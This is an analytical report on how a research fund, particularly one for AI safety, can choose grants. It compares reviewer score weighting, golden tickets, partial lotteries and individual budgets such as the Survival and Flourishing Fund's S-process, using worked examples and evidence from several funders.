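When reviewers weigh the criteria differently, the fund can choose the weights for them. The organisers of AAAI 2013, an AI conference, told reviewers how to turn scores on eight criteria into an overall recommendation because they wanted "exciting but imperfect" papers to beat "safe but solid" ones. One instruction was to strongly accept any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and did not score 1 on any. As Noothigattu and colleagues point out, a dull paper could qualify by being clearly written, and many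 reviewers ignored the instructions.

Their alternative is to learn the weighting from the reviews themselves. A program looks for the rule that best reproduces reviewers' overall recommendations from their criteria scores, with the constraint that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the result. It then replaces each reviewer's recommendation with the rule's. On 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference, this method selected 79.2% of the papers the conference had accepted. It would stop one reviewer who cares only about experiments from getting a novel idea rejected, but if most reviewers undervalue novelty, the rule will also give it too little weight. An AI safety fund would also have too few reviews to learn from. It could instead set the weights by hand and calculate the overall score itself, so that it doesn't depend on reviewers following weighting instructions.

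When reviewers estimate value and probability separately, the fund also has to decide whether to average before or after multiplying. In the earlier example of a theory of how AI systems acquire goals, Reviewers A and B each arrived at an expected value of 8, so the average is 8. If the fund instead averages their estimates of the value (200 and 40), the chance that the theory works (5% and 40%) and the chance that developers adopt it (80% and 50%), it gets 120, 22.5% and 65%, which multiply to about 18.

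Averaging the totals makes sense if each reviewer's estimates are related. For example, a reviewer may think that success would be valuable because the problem is deep, and that the theory will probably fail for the same reason. Averaging the separate estimates makes sense if they are unrelated, for instance because different people supplied them. When the two methods give very different results, the fund should ask the reviewers whether their estimates are related before it relies on either number.

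When reviewers hold different views of how AI becomes dangerous, a plain mean makes the result depend on which reviewers were chosen. Suppose B's two 9s come from managers who expect AI systems to develop dangerous goals, and its 2 from one who worries about people misusing obedient systems. The mean gives the first view twice the weight of the second only because two of its supporters read the proposal. If the fund thinks the two views equally likely, it should average within each view first, which gives 9 and 2, and then take the midpoint, 5.5, which is below A's 7. On the scale where each point doubles the value, the same method gives B 129 and A 64. Whether B wins depends on how much more a 9 is worth than a 7, so the fund has to define its scale as well as its weights. If its managers can't agree on weights, they could divide some of the money between the views and let supporters of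 each choose what to fund.

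## Golden tickets and lotteries

Instead of combining scores into one number when reviewers disagree, a fund can let a single reviewer choose a proposal out of conviction, whatever the others think. Funders call this a golden ticket, a wildcard or a decisive vote. A fund can also hold a partial lottery, which is a random draw among the proposals that reviewers consider fundable, on the assumption that the reviewers have no further information worth using. Several foundations have tried one or both methods on unconventional research, but they have published little about whether the projects chosen this way turned out better.

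### How the Villum Experiment works

The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, funds high-risk research through the Villum Experiment, which awards grants of up to DKK 2 million for up to two years. The foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* argues that panels which decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem unripe, too risky or even naive.

Villum Foundation's flow chart *Villum Experiment selection process* sets out the steps. Staff first check that each proposal is eligible. Three members of a 21-person panel then rate it without knowing who wrote it. The panel's members have no connection to Danish research institutions and never meet or discuss the proposals. The foundation ranks the proposals by their ratings and screens the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants. The screening can disqualify someone who lacks the expertise for the project, but it can't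 change the order of the rest. The foundation says that everyone the panel put forward in earlier rounds passed the screening.

On the review form for the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment*, reviewers assess a proposal's originality, its potential impact and whether the idea is unlikely to suit a conventional programme. The last criterion credits a proposal for something that would count against it elsewhere. Reviewers also give an overall rating, from "unsuitable" to "outstanding", and state how confident they are. The foundation uses their confidence to break ties, which may hurt the strangest proposals, since few reviewers will feel confident about those.

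Each reviewer may cast one decisive vote and must explain it in writing. The foundation "strives to grant" proposals with such votes, so a vote gives a proposal very high priority but doesn't guarantee funding. In 2017 the programme made 38 grants worth DKK 70 million, according to the Natural History Museum of Denmark's *Grants for bold research ideas*. If 21 reviewers all voted for different proposals, their choices could fill more than half of a round that size.

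### What funders have learned from tickets

Science|Business reports that a sizable proportion of Villum's successful grants would not have won under a system based on committee consensus. This doesn't show how much the decisive vote contributed, because the programme also hides applicants' names, keeps reviewers apart and asks them to reward ideas that don't fit elsewhere, and any of these could change who wins. Using different reviewers could also change the winners, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. To isolate the vote's effect, the foundation would have to rank each round's proposals with and without the decisive votes. That would show which winners owed their grants to a vote, but not whether they did better than the proposals they displaced.

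Researchers at Aarhus University have a grant from the foundation to study the programme. Their project description, *A study of the influence of blind peer review on the nature*, lists the golden ticket as a feature of interest, but the published results don't cover it. Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider (2025), in *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*, analysed 2,041 applications from 2017 to 2021. They found a small gender gap in success rates, which disappeared once they accounted for discipline and applicants' experience. Their summary describes funding as depending solely on ranked review scores, which omits the decisive votes. Another part of the project, *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, interviewed 24 grant holders, who regarded mainstream funding as conservative and controlling. Grant holders can describe what the money let them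 do, but they can't tell whether the other reviewers would have rejected them.

The Volkswagen Foundation gives jurors a similar wild card in Experiment!, its programme for bold ideas. Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance* describes how, in autumn 2017, a jury of eight approved 17 proposals directly, one of them because a juror played the card against the votes of the others. This was only one project, and it might still have won in the lottery that followed.

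The US National Science Foundation (NSF) may eventually provide better evidence. Erwin Gianchandani, who leads its technology directorate, told Science|Business that he wanted to try tickets on research close to market, where success shows quickly. With basic research, he said, it could take 15 to 20 years to learn whether the ticketed projects had more potential. In July 2026 a White House report recommended tickets, and COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* describes the directorate as already piloting them. NSF's budget request for 2027 proposes further trials, but the agency does not appear to have published any results. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, points out that tickets will rescue only a few projects in each call, so a funder will need many years to collect enough to evaluate.

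### Using a ticket before or after seeing other opinions

Feliciani distinguishes "postal" tickets, which reviewers use before they know what the other reviewers think, from "panel" tickets, which they use during or after the discussion. Villum's decisive votes are postal, and Volkswagen's wild card is a panel ticket. The NSF plan also sounds like a panel ticket, since Gianchandani describes a reviewer elevating a proposal that the rest of the panel is less excited about.

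Nobody can talk a reviewer out of using a postal ticket, but the reviewer may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. Suppose ten reviewers each read 30 of 100 proposals, so that every proposal gets three reviews, and the fund supports the 20 with the best averages. Suppose also that a single review has a reliability of 0.25, which is typical of the Norwegian funders, and that errors follow a bell curve. If each reviewer gave their ticket to the proposal they scored highest, about eight of the ten tickets would go to proposals that had already won. Even at a reliability of 0.08, the figure for NIH, about seven would. Reviewers could waste fewer tickets by guessing which of their favourites the others will dislike, but then the ticket's usefulness would depend on how well they predict their colleagues.

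A panel ticket avoids this waste, but a reviewer may not want to use one after hearing everyone else attack the proposal. Feliciani also mentions the risk to the reviewer's reputation. But the discussion may reveal that the proposal rests on an incorrect proof, in which case the reviewer should not use the ticket.

An AI safety fund could get most of the benefits of both. Each reviewer would rank three proposals before seeing any other scores. The fund would apply the ticket to the reviewer's highest-ranked proposal that did not win funding on its scores. It would then show the reviewer the others' objections and ask for a written reply, and the reviewer could still withdraw the ticket. Feliciani similarly suggests that the reviewer explain why the proposal might not win funding and why it deserves funding anyway.

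### When one champion is enough

Venture capital firms, which also depend on a few successful investments, can also choose between two voting rules. An investment committee can require a majority of its partners to support a company, or use champion voting, in which one enthusiastic partner is enough.

A simple model shows when champion voting is useful. Suppose a committee of five partners sees 1,000 start-ups, ten of which are exceptional. Each partner independently recognises an exceptional start-up 30% of the time and mistakes an ordinary one for exceptional 2% of the time.

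| Rule | Exceptional start-ups backed, out of 10 | Ordinary start-ups backed, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One champion is enough | 8.3 | 95 |
| Three of five must agree | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Majority voting almost never backs a bad start-up, but it misses most of the good ones. If every investment costs the same and ordinary start-ups return nothing, champion voting earns more than majority voting once an exceptional start-up returns about 15 times its cost. If it returns only five times, champion voting loses money and majority voting makes a little.

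The model's assumptions favour champion voting and may not hold for a research fund. The committee can fund 103 investments under champion voting and two under the other rule, while a fund that makes 20 grants a year has to limit how many proposals its reviewers can champion, for instance by giving each reviewer a single ticket. The model also assumes that partners make independent mistakes. If they all admire the same fashionable idea, adding more partners leads to few new discoveries. The model also ignores downside risk.

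### A test on rejected conference papers

Nobody has compared real tickets with other ways of spending the same money. The nearest test is by Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, who used the public scores of 10,625 papers that the conference ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang asked which rejected papers would have earned the most citations if the conference had accepted a few more, and ranked them by several rules:

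- The runners-up rule takes the papers with the best average scores.
- The minority-support rule looks for a lone enthusiast. It takes papers with the widest gap between the highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the average and the number of reviewers.
- The highest-score rule uses each paper's single best score.
- A lottery draws from all the rejected papers.

Each rule chose enough papers to increase the number accepted by 10%. Wang compared the chosen papers' citation percentiles among all submissions from the same year. The runners-up were 7.75 percentile points above the papers with minority support (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09), which did about as well as papers chosen by lottery. Wang also matched 698 pairs of rejected papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the acceptance threshold. That reviewer's support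 made almost no difference to citations.

This seriously challenges the idea that a lone high score contains information that the average loses. But the minority-support rule ignores a paper's average score by design, and a sensible reviewer with one ticket wouldn't. The plain highest-score rule beat the lottery by 5.6 points, nearly as much as the runners-up rule, which beat it by 6.6. Once Wang adjusted the highest score for the average, the advantage disappeared. So a ticket may well pick good papers, but mostly ones that were next in line by average score.

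The test has other limits, most of which Wang acknowledges. No reviewer used a ticket, so the scores can't reflect anything that a reviewer would reveal only when forced to choose one paper. Wang could find later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers. The main comparison also uses average results, whereas supporters of tickets hope for a few extraordinary successes.

Programme directors at ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, can choose projects without a panel's agreement. Wang cites a study by Goldstein and Kearney (2024), which found that the directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and that this didn't significantly reduce short-term performance. The study didn't test what another selection rule would have achieved with the same money.

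When a US stimulus package briefly gave NIH's heart, lung and blood institute more money, the institute funded 165 runners-up that it would normally have rejected. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants above the usual funding cutoff. A fund considering golden tickets should therefore compare them with funding its runners-up, which it has already reviewed and can fund without a new procedure.

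Reviewers with golden tickets would have many rejected proposals to choose from. In Swiss data that Wang examined, 53 of 239 unfunded proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line.

### Kinds of partial lottery

In 1998 Greenberg proposed abolishing review panels and drawing lots among all qualified applicants. Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, know of no funder that has done so. They divide the lotteries that funders use into three kinds.

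| Kind of lottery | What reviewers decide | What the draw decides | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaking | The full ranking | Which of the proposals tied at the funding line win | Swiss National Science Foundation, Research Council of Norway |
| With bypass | Which proposals win outright and which are fundable | The remaining grants | Volkswagen Foundation, Novo Nordisk Foundation, Austrian Science Fund |
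| All fundable proposals | Which proposals are fundable | All the grants | Health Research Council of New Zealand, British Academy |

New Zealand's Health Research Council started its Explorer Grants in 2013, according to *Mavericks and Lotteries* (2018). Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is good enough to enter the lottery. In the programme's early years, the council awarded only three to eleven grants a year by lottery. In a survey cited by Wang, applicants favoured randomisation by roughly two to one.

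The Volkswagen Foundation added a lottery to its Experiment! programme in 2017 to help ideas that no juror championed. Applicants sent an anonymous outline of up to 1,000 words and could win €120,000 for up to 18 months. The foundation shortlisted 119 of that autumn's 594 proposals. The jury approved 17 of these and ruled out 34. The remaining 85, including the 17 already approved, entered the draw.

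The Volkswagen Foundation drew 17 proposals by lottery, five of which the jury had also chosen, so it made 29 grants in total. It had doubled the number of possible grants beforehand, so the lottery took no grants away from the jury's choices. Because both methods chose from the same pool, the foundation could compare the jury's choices with a random sample of fundable proposals. This is a good design for a fund that can afford the extra grants. The foundation planned to compare the projects' results, and *Originality and quality through partially randomised methods* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2018) describes a study of the procedure that was due to run until 2022.

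The Novo Nordisk Foundation, whose panels slightly disadvantaged novel proposals, ran a three-year trial that combined committee selection with a lottery. According to Mesa, in *Q&A*, the trial covered two types of grant, worth $500,000 and $800,000, which together made up roughly 10% of the foundation's research project funding.

### Drawing lots around the Swiss funding line

A funder that breaks ties by lottery has to define a tie. Two proposals with averages of 7.1 and 7.0 have different scores, but another set of reviewers might easily reverse their order. In an Australian study that Wang cites, 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers.

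Heyard and colleagues (2022), in work for the Swiss National Science Foundation, propose to treat proposals as tied when the scores can't reliably place them on either side of the funding line. The method is Bayesian, which means that it starts with an assumption about how proposals vary in quality and updates it using the reviewers' votes. In outline, it works like this:

1. A statistical model separates differences between proposals from errors in the votes. It pulls extreme averages towards the middle, because a very high average is probably partly luck.
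2. The model gives each proposal an estimated rank and an interval of plausible ranks around it.
3. The funder draws a provisional funding line at the last proposal it can afford.
4. It funds proposals whose whole interval lies above the line and rejects those whose whole interval lies below it.
5. It draws lots among proposals whose intervals cross the line, until the money runs out.

The size of the draw depends on the reliability of the scores and the width of the intervals around them. A simplified example has 100 proposals, 20 grants and 50% intervals, meaning that each interval has an even chance of containing the proposal's true value. If the average score has a reliability of 0.75, the funder would support about 11 proposals directly and draw the other nine winners from a pool of about 22. At a reliability of 0.5, it would support about six directly and draw 14 from a pool of about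 37. With 95% intervals and the same reliability of 0.5, it would support none directly and put about 87 proposals in the draw.

So a funder could turn a modest tie-break into nearly a full lottery by choosing a conventional 95% interval. It should decide beforehand how many grants it is willing to leave to chance and check which interval that implies.

### What a lottery costs and what it changes

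Two proposals can have overlapping intervals even though one is probably better. In the simplified example with a reliability of 0.5 and even-chance intervals, the draw would fund about nine of the 20 truly best proposals, while strict ranking would fund about 11. This is the main objection to lotteries in Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV*, which argues that peer review predicts impact substantially better than chance, though far from perfectly.

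If two proposals are both good enough to enter, a draw can also fund one and reject the other even when all three reviewers preferred the rejected one, which looks absurd. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects to simple lotteries above a threshold for this reason, and would require that a funder never support a proposal over one that clearly dominates it.

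But ranking by expert judgement also has a weakness, because experts judge new ideas by past experience. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* cites models in which adding a random element does better than relying entirely on expert judgement. Supporters and opponents of lotteries disagree mainly about whether reviewers' errors are random or shared. If the errors are random, the ranking is still the best available guide, and a lottery discards information. If reviewers share a prejudice against some kind of work, following their ranking repeats the mistake every round, while a lottery sometimes avoids it.

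Feliciani and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of error into a computer simulation. A panel's evaluation *x* of proposal *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *x̂*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*λ*

where *x̂* is the evaluation the same panel would give with unlimited time and knowledge, *ε* is random error, *b* is a feature of the proposal that shouldn't affect its evaluation, and *λ* is how strongly the panel lets it. Feliciani and colleagues use gender as their example of such a feature, but an unfamiliar topic could play the same part. They then measured how closely each selection procedure matched the ideal evaluation, how much the bias affected its decisions, and how evenly it spread the money.

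Tie-breaking lotteries performed much like ordinary peer review on all three measures, presumably because they leave few decisions to chance. An AI safety fund that draws lots only between exact ties would therefore probably not support more unconventional work. Results for lotteries with a bypass varied markedly with how the funder set them up. In these lotteries, the share of grants decided by the draw may matter more than the decision to hold one.

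The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme screens anonymous proposals for plausibility, has an international jury identify the fundable ones, and then chooses the winners partly at random. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that funding was less strongly linked to applicants' past citations, and more strongly linked to signs of novelty, than in the fund's conventional grants. The projects' citation results also varied more, as one would hope in a programme for high-risk research. About a quarter of grant holders said they had failed to achieve their original aims, though most had no difficulty publishing what they found.

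Vingre attributes the change in what gets funded to the lottery. But 1000 Ideas also offers smaller grants and tells applicants that failure is acceptable, and these features may have attracted different proposals. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026) describes the effects of lotteries as largely unknown. It notes that a lottery can't help people who never apply, and recommends that funders start with small grants and publish how the draw works.

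### One AI safety round under each method

Suppose an AI safety fund receives 100 proposals and can make 20 grants. Ten reviewers each score 30 proposals, so every proposal gets three scores. The average of those three scores has a reliability of 0.5. The fund gives its first 16 grants to the proposals with the best averages and must then decide how to award the last four.

The programme could fund the next four proposals in the ranking. It could draw lots among the next 24, giving each a one-in-six chance. Or it could give tickets to four of the ten reviewers, rotating the tickets among reviewers from round to round. After seeing the first 16 winners, each ticket holder would choose one of the remaining proposals they had read.

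The table shows the probability that each of the last four grants goes to one of the 20 truly best proposals. It assumes that each ticket holder chooses the remaining proposal they scored highest and has no information beyond what their scores already reflect.

| How the fund awards the last four grants | Chance that each goes to a top-20 proposal | Expected number out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Next four in the ranking | 39% | 1.6 |
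| Draw among the next 24 | 28% | 1.1 |
| Four tickets | 25% | 1.0 |
| Draw among all 84 remaining proposals | 12% | 0.5 |

Runners-up do best here because the model assumes that all reviewers are equally reliable and make independent errors, so the average already captures all the information about quality that the scores contain. A ticket can do better only if its holder knows something that isn't in the scores. To match the runners-up, that extra knowledge would have to raise ticket holders' chance of picking a top-20 proposal from 25% to 39%.

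A ticket holder could meet that standard by working through the mathematics of a proposal that the other two reviewers only skimmed. Choosing a single proposal for a ticket can also show how strongly the holder feels about it, which scores may hide because the scale has a maximum.

The choice of method matters more for an individual unconventional proposal than these averages suggest. Suppose the proposal for a mathematical theory of how AI systems acquire goals comes 35th because one reviewer loves it and two don't. If the fund supports the next four proposals in the ranking, it has no chance. In the draw among the next 24, it has a 17% chance, the same as a dull proposal that came 34th. With golden tickets for four of the ten reviewers, its chance is 40% if the reviewer who loves it would choose it first, and close to zero otherwise.

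A ticket therefore suits a dispute in which one reviewer claims to know why the others are wrong, while a draw suits proposals that the reviewers still can't rank after discussing them. The fund could offer two tickets and draw lots for the other two places, but the draw should include fewer than 24 proposals unless the fund has reason to believe its reviewers share a bias. If no ticket holder can answer the other reviewers' objections in writing, the place should go to a runner-up.

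Copying Villum's anonymity would be harder. Villum asks reviewers on its form whether they could identify the applicant or institution, and AI safety reviewers often could, because the field is so small. A reviewer might use a ticket for a friend, a former student or a rival of someone they dislike, and no other reviewer could outvote them. The fund should bar reviewers from using tickets on proposals by their collaborators and recent colleagues, even if this leaves some unusual agendas without anyone qualified to champion them.

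## Giving individual recommenders their own budgets

A golden ticket lets a reviewer fund one proposal against the others' wishes. A funder can go further and give each reviewer a budget, so no proposal needs a second person's agreement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does this. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian engineer who helped build Skype and invested early in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026), he has helped direct about $150 million through the fund to more than 300 projects.

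### How the S-process divides the money

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains the main steps:

1. Each recommender, SFF's name for someone who evaluates applications, states how much each further dollar to each applicant would be worth. The value usually falls as a grant grows, since an applicant spends the first $50,000 on what it needs most.
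2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their values.
3. The funder states, in the same way, how much it is worth to entrust each further dollar to each recommender.
4. A computer simulation divides the money among the applicants.
5. The funder can adjust the final amounts.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been an SFF recommender four times, explains the simulation in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Recommenders take turns, each giving a little money to whichever applicant they value most at that point.

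Suppose a funder trusts two recommenders, Ruth and Omar, equally and gives each $100,000. The applicants are a lab that tests AI models, a policy group, and the team that wants to develop a mathematical theory of how AI systems acquire goals. The table shows what each recommender thinks an applicant's first, second and third $50,000 would be worth.

| Applicant | Ruth's values | Omar's values | Average |
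|---|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | 10, 8, 6 | 7, 6, 5 | 8.5, 7, 5.5 |
| Policy group | 7, 4, 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 6, 3.5, 1.5 |
| Theory of goals | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 4 | 4.5, 4, 2 |

Ruth gives her first $50,000 to the lab. Omar now values adding to the lab's grant at 6 and starting the theory project at 9, so he gives his first $50,000 to the theory project. On the next turn, each gives another $50,000 to the same project as before. The lab and the theory project end up with $100,000 each, and the policy group gets nothing.

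If the funder had used the average values instead, it would have given $150,000 to the lab, $50,000 to the policy group and nothing to the theory project. Both recommenders see some value in the policy group, but neither ranks it first. Ruth thinks the theory project is worthless, but that doesn't reduce its grant, because Omar funds it from his own share. SFF says it designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender is excited about.

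The policy group does better when there is more money. With $150,000 each, Ruth would give the group $50,000 on her third turn, and Omar would use his third turn to add to the lab's grant. The grants also depend on how much the funder trusts each recommender. If the funder gave Ruth $150,000 and Omar only $50,000, the theory project would get half as much as before.

The simulation compares each recommender's values only with that recommender's other values. If Omar doubled all of his, the result would be the same. So the S-process doesn't require a shared unit of value, which AI safety reviewers have trouble agreeing on, and recommenders can't gain influence by exaggerating all their values.

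A recommender can still gain by misreporting one value. Suppose Ruth and Omar can each make only one grant, and Ruth goes first. Both rate the lab at 10, and Ruth rates the policy group at 9. If she reports honestly, she funds the lab and Omar funds something else. If she lowers the lab's rating to 8, she funds the policy group and Omar funds the lab, so both get funded. Mowshowitz accepts that recommenders can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious. He credits SFF with getting participants to cooperate and excluding those who don't.

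### The 2025 round and its three tracks

In 2025, twelve recommenders directed $34.33 million, well above SFF's estimate of $10–20 million. About $29 million of this was for organisations working on AI, including policy groups and a journalism centre as well as researchers.

SFF divided the recommenders into three tracks. The Main Track had no special theme. Recommenders in the Fairness Track looked for ways to use AI to empower disadvantaged people, and those in the Freedom Track looked for ways to prevent concentrations of authority. Applicants could flag their proposals for either theme, but recommenders in every track could fund any eligible application.

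| Track | Recommenders | SFF's estimate | Amount recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |

The remaining $3.58 million came from a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated participant whose values are the average of everyone's. SFF therefore directed about a tenth of the money by consensus and left the rest to individuals. An ordinary funder that reserves a share for unconventional proposals does roughly the reverse.

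The tracks affected who made the decisions more than what the money was for. Applications flagged for freedom, including those also flagged for fairness, received $11.82 million from all sources. So the Freedom Track must have given at least $2.2 million to applications that hadn't mentioned its theme. A funder that wants to protect money for one kind of work would need stricter rules.

One group's enthusiasm can be enough to get a proposal funded. Of the 88 recommendations SFF lists, 33 received money from only one of the three tracks, and 57 received nothing from the synthetic mean recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, received $1.56 million from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. FAR.AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the synthetic mean recommender, which suggests that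 many recommenders liked it moderately.

These figures don't show how many of the winners an ordinary panel would have rejected. A project could get nothing from the synthetic mean recommender because others had already given it as much as it could use well. SFF also publishes amounts by track, not by recommender, so outsiders can't tell whether one recommender or several supported a grant.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can rerun the simulation with a larger budget because the recommenders state values for every level of funding. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows what another $5 million or $15 million would have supported. METR, which tests what AI models can do, would have received $220,000 more from the extra $5 million, or $1.21 million more from the extra $15 million. Other donors can use these results without evaluating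 every applicant, though they would repeat the recommenders' mistakes.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each new round has its own recommenders, who consider only applications to that round, so its money is reserved for that theme. The fund expected to announce the main results in September 2026, but doesn't appear to have done so by early October.

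### Grants from one person within weeks

A round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) S-process takes six to eight months. For applicants who can't wait that long, SFF has about 40 "Speculators", each of whom can approve a grant alone. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) puts their combined budget at about $20 million and says an applicant could hear back in as little as a week.

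Recommenders in the next round judge these grants, and each Speculator's budget changes accordingly. In SFF's example, Alice starts with $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute, leaving $150,000. The recommenders' values imply that her grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the best use of money in the round. Tallinn has decided to pay back three times this value, so Alice gets $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000. If the recommenders had thought the grant worthless, her budget would have stayed at $150,000. At this rate, she breaks even if they value the grant at about $16,700, a third of what it cost.

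Alice therefore has a reason to fund what she expects the recommenders to like. This could discourage unconventional grants, although she may need only one enthusiastic recommender with enough money to direct. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also says she is free to back projects that the S-process is unlikely to value, if she accepts the effect on her budget. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warns that individuals choose these grants and that some may not match the fund's long-term vision.

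Speculators had already paid out $6.15 million, or 18%, of the money recommended in 2025. They had also paid some grantees a total of $590,000 more than the recommenders later thought those grantees should get. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000, but the recommenders settled on $85,000. The excess was about 9% of the speculation money that SFF reports having distributed, which seems acceptable in return for faster funding. But the $590,000 covers only organisations on the final list, so the total excess was higher if Speculators also gave money to applicants for whom the recommenders then recommended nothing.

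Speculators also control entry to the S-process. An applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure of consideration, and SFF says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can admit an application without one, but rarely do. In principle, an unusual proposal can therefore be funded with the support of one Speculator and then one recommender, without majority support.

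### Nine minutes per application

Recommenders' main complaint is lack of time. SFF expects them to spend about 30 hours on a round, according to Mowshowitz, and the 2026 round had over 200 applications. That allows about nine minutes per application, even if they hold no meetings. Although Mowshowitz already knew many of the applicants and has sometimes spent several times as long as SFF expects, he still felt "starved for time" and thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that recommenders couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb.

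A recommender who has nine minutes per proposal will probably favour familiar people and organisations. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's team spent hours on each written evaluation of a proposal that NIH had rejected. Unknown researchers with strange ideas need a careful reader most, so the time limit could cancel out much of the advantage of needing only one supporter.

The values that recommenders enter can also reward applicants for asking for more money. Suppose a recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 10 and has the value of each further dollar fall in a straight line to zero at the maximum the applicant could use. If that maximum is $200,000, the next dollar is worth 5 once the grant reaches $100,000. If the applicant claims it could use $400,000, the next dollar at that point is worth 7.5, so the larger request makes the same $100,000 grant look more valuable. Recommenders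 can correct for this by drawing a steeper curve, but that also takes time.

Mowshowitz also finds it hard to express many conflicting considerations as the value of one more dollar. The S-process combines recommenders' opinions well, but it doesn't collect estimates of how likely a project is to succeed. If Omar's theory project fails, SFF won't know whether he had given it a 5% or a 50% chance of success. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which announced a related scheme, says that scheme's allocation depends on "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions".

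Oliver Habryka, who helped design the speculation grants, launched a platform in 2026 meant to fix some of these problems. It runs a version of the S-process for any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year, and was expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Evaluators don't have to read every application, so they can concentrate on subjects they know. This should improve their judgements, but a proposal that fits nobody's subject may go unread. The announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, adds that donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much they are giving away. This makes it harder to leave others to pay, though a donor who hides their interest entirely still pays nothing.

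### Regrantors and programme managers

Manifund, a charity that runs a funding website, uses a simpler arrangement called regranting, in which it gives individuals their own budgets and lets them choose the recipients. Manifund publishes the projects and the regrantors' reasons online, and its staff check each grant before paying it. Unlike SFF's recommenders, a regrantor doesn't have to compare 200 applications at a set time, and can offer money to someone who never thought of applying. The disadvantage is that nobody has to compare that person with the alternatives.

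Public agencies let staff called programme managers decide how to spend part of the budget. Their record suggests that permission to take risks isn't enough to make them do so. Managers at the US National Science Foundation could put up to 5% of their programme budgets into small high-risk grants but used less than 1%. This money came out of their ordinary grants, where they could cite reviewers' scores if a project failed. SFF's Speculators have a budget only for high-risk grants, and a good grant gives them more to spend. A fund that wants its staff to back unconventional work should give them a budget for it as well as permission.

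Programme directors at the energy agency ARPA-E made more use of their freedom. Goldstein and Kearney found that they especially favoured disputed proposals that at least one outside expert rated highly. But these directors are hired to find unusual projects and manage them closely, so their experience may not apply to volunteers who have 30 hours available.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors even more freedom, because each designs a whole programme around their own idea. David Dalrymple, the first director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, built it around his view that developers should be able to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within safe limits. A panel might never have agreed to spend so much on one contested idea. But a researcher who rejects the director's idea has little chance of funding from the programme,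 so delegation on this scale produces variety only if an agency appoints directors who disagree with one another.

Conviction at several funders can also build up, since Coefficient Giving's grants for mathematical approaches to AI safety overlap with what ARIA funds.

### Favouritism and conflicts of interest

A recommender with their own budget can favour a friend without having to persuade anyone else, as a panel member would. In AI safety, nearly everyone qualified to judge a proposal knows some of the applicants. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, lead MIRI, which received $1.6 million in that round. Habryka is a Speculator and leads Lightcone Infrastructure, which received $1.3 million. Dalrymple was on SFF's list of Speculators in February 2025, as were five of the nine recommenders who agreed to be named that year.

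None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. SFF's recommenders declare their conflicts and can't direct money to organisations where they have one. Nearly all of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track, where neither of its leaders was a recommender. When SFF assesses a speculation grant, it also excludes the values assigned by the recommender who made the grant.

But these rules only cover decisions in which someone has an obvious stake. Recommenders who discuss applications together for months may not want to give a colleague's organisation a low rating. And when few people understand a subject, the person who has to recuse themselves may be the only one who can tell whether an unusual proposal is any good.

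Social closeness also reduces the variety that separate budgets are supposed to bring. If 40 Speculators read an unusual proposal and each has an independent 5% chance of liking it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If they instead form two circles of friends, and everyone within a circle always agrees, that chance falls to about 10%. SFF invites some new recommenders, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that Watson, Mowshowitz and Solaiman served on the same specialised tracks in both 2024 and 2025. Reappointing experienced recommenders saves time when there are 200 applications to read, but it also gives the same people's tastes more weight.

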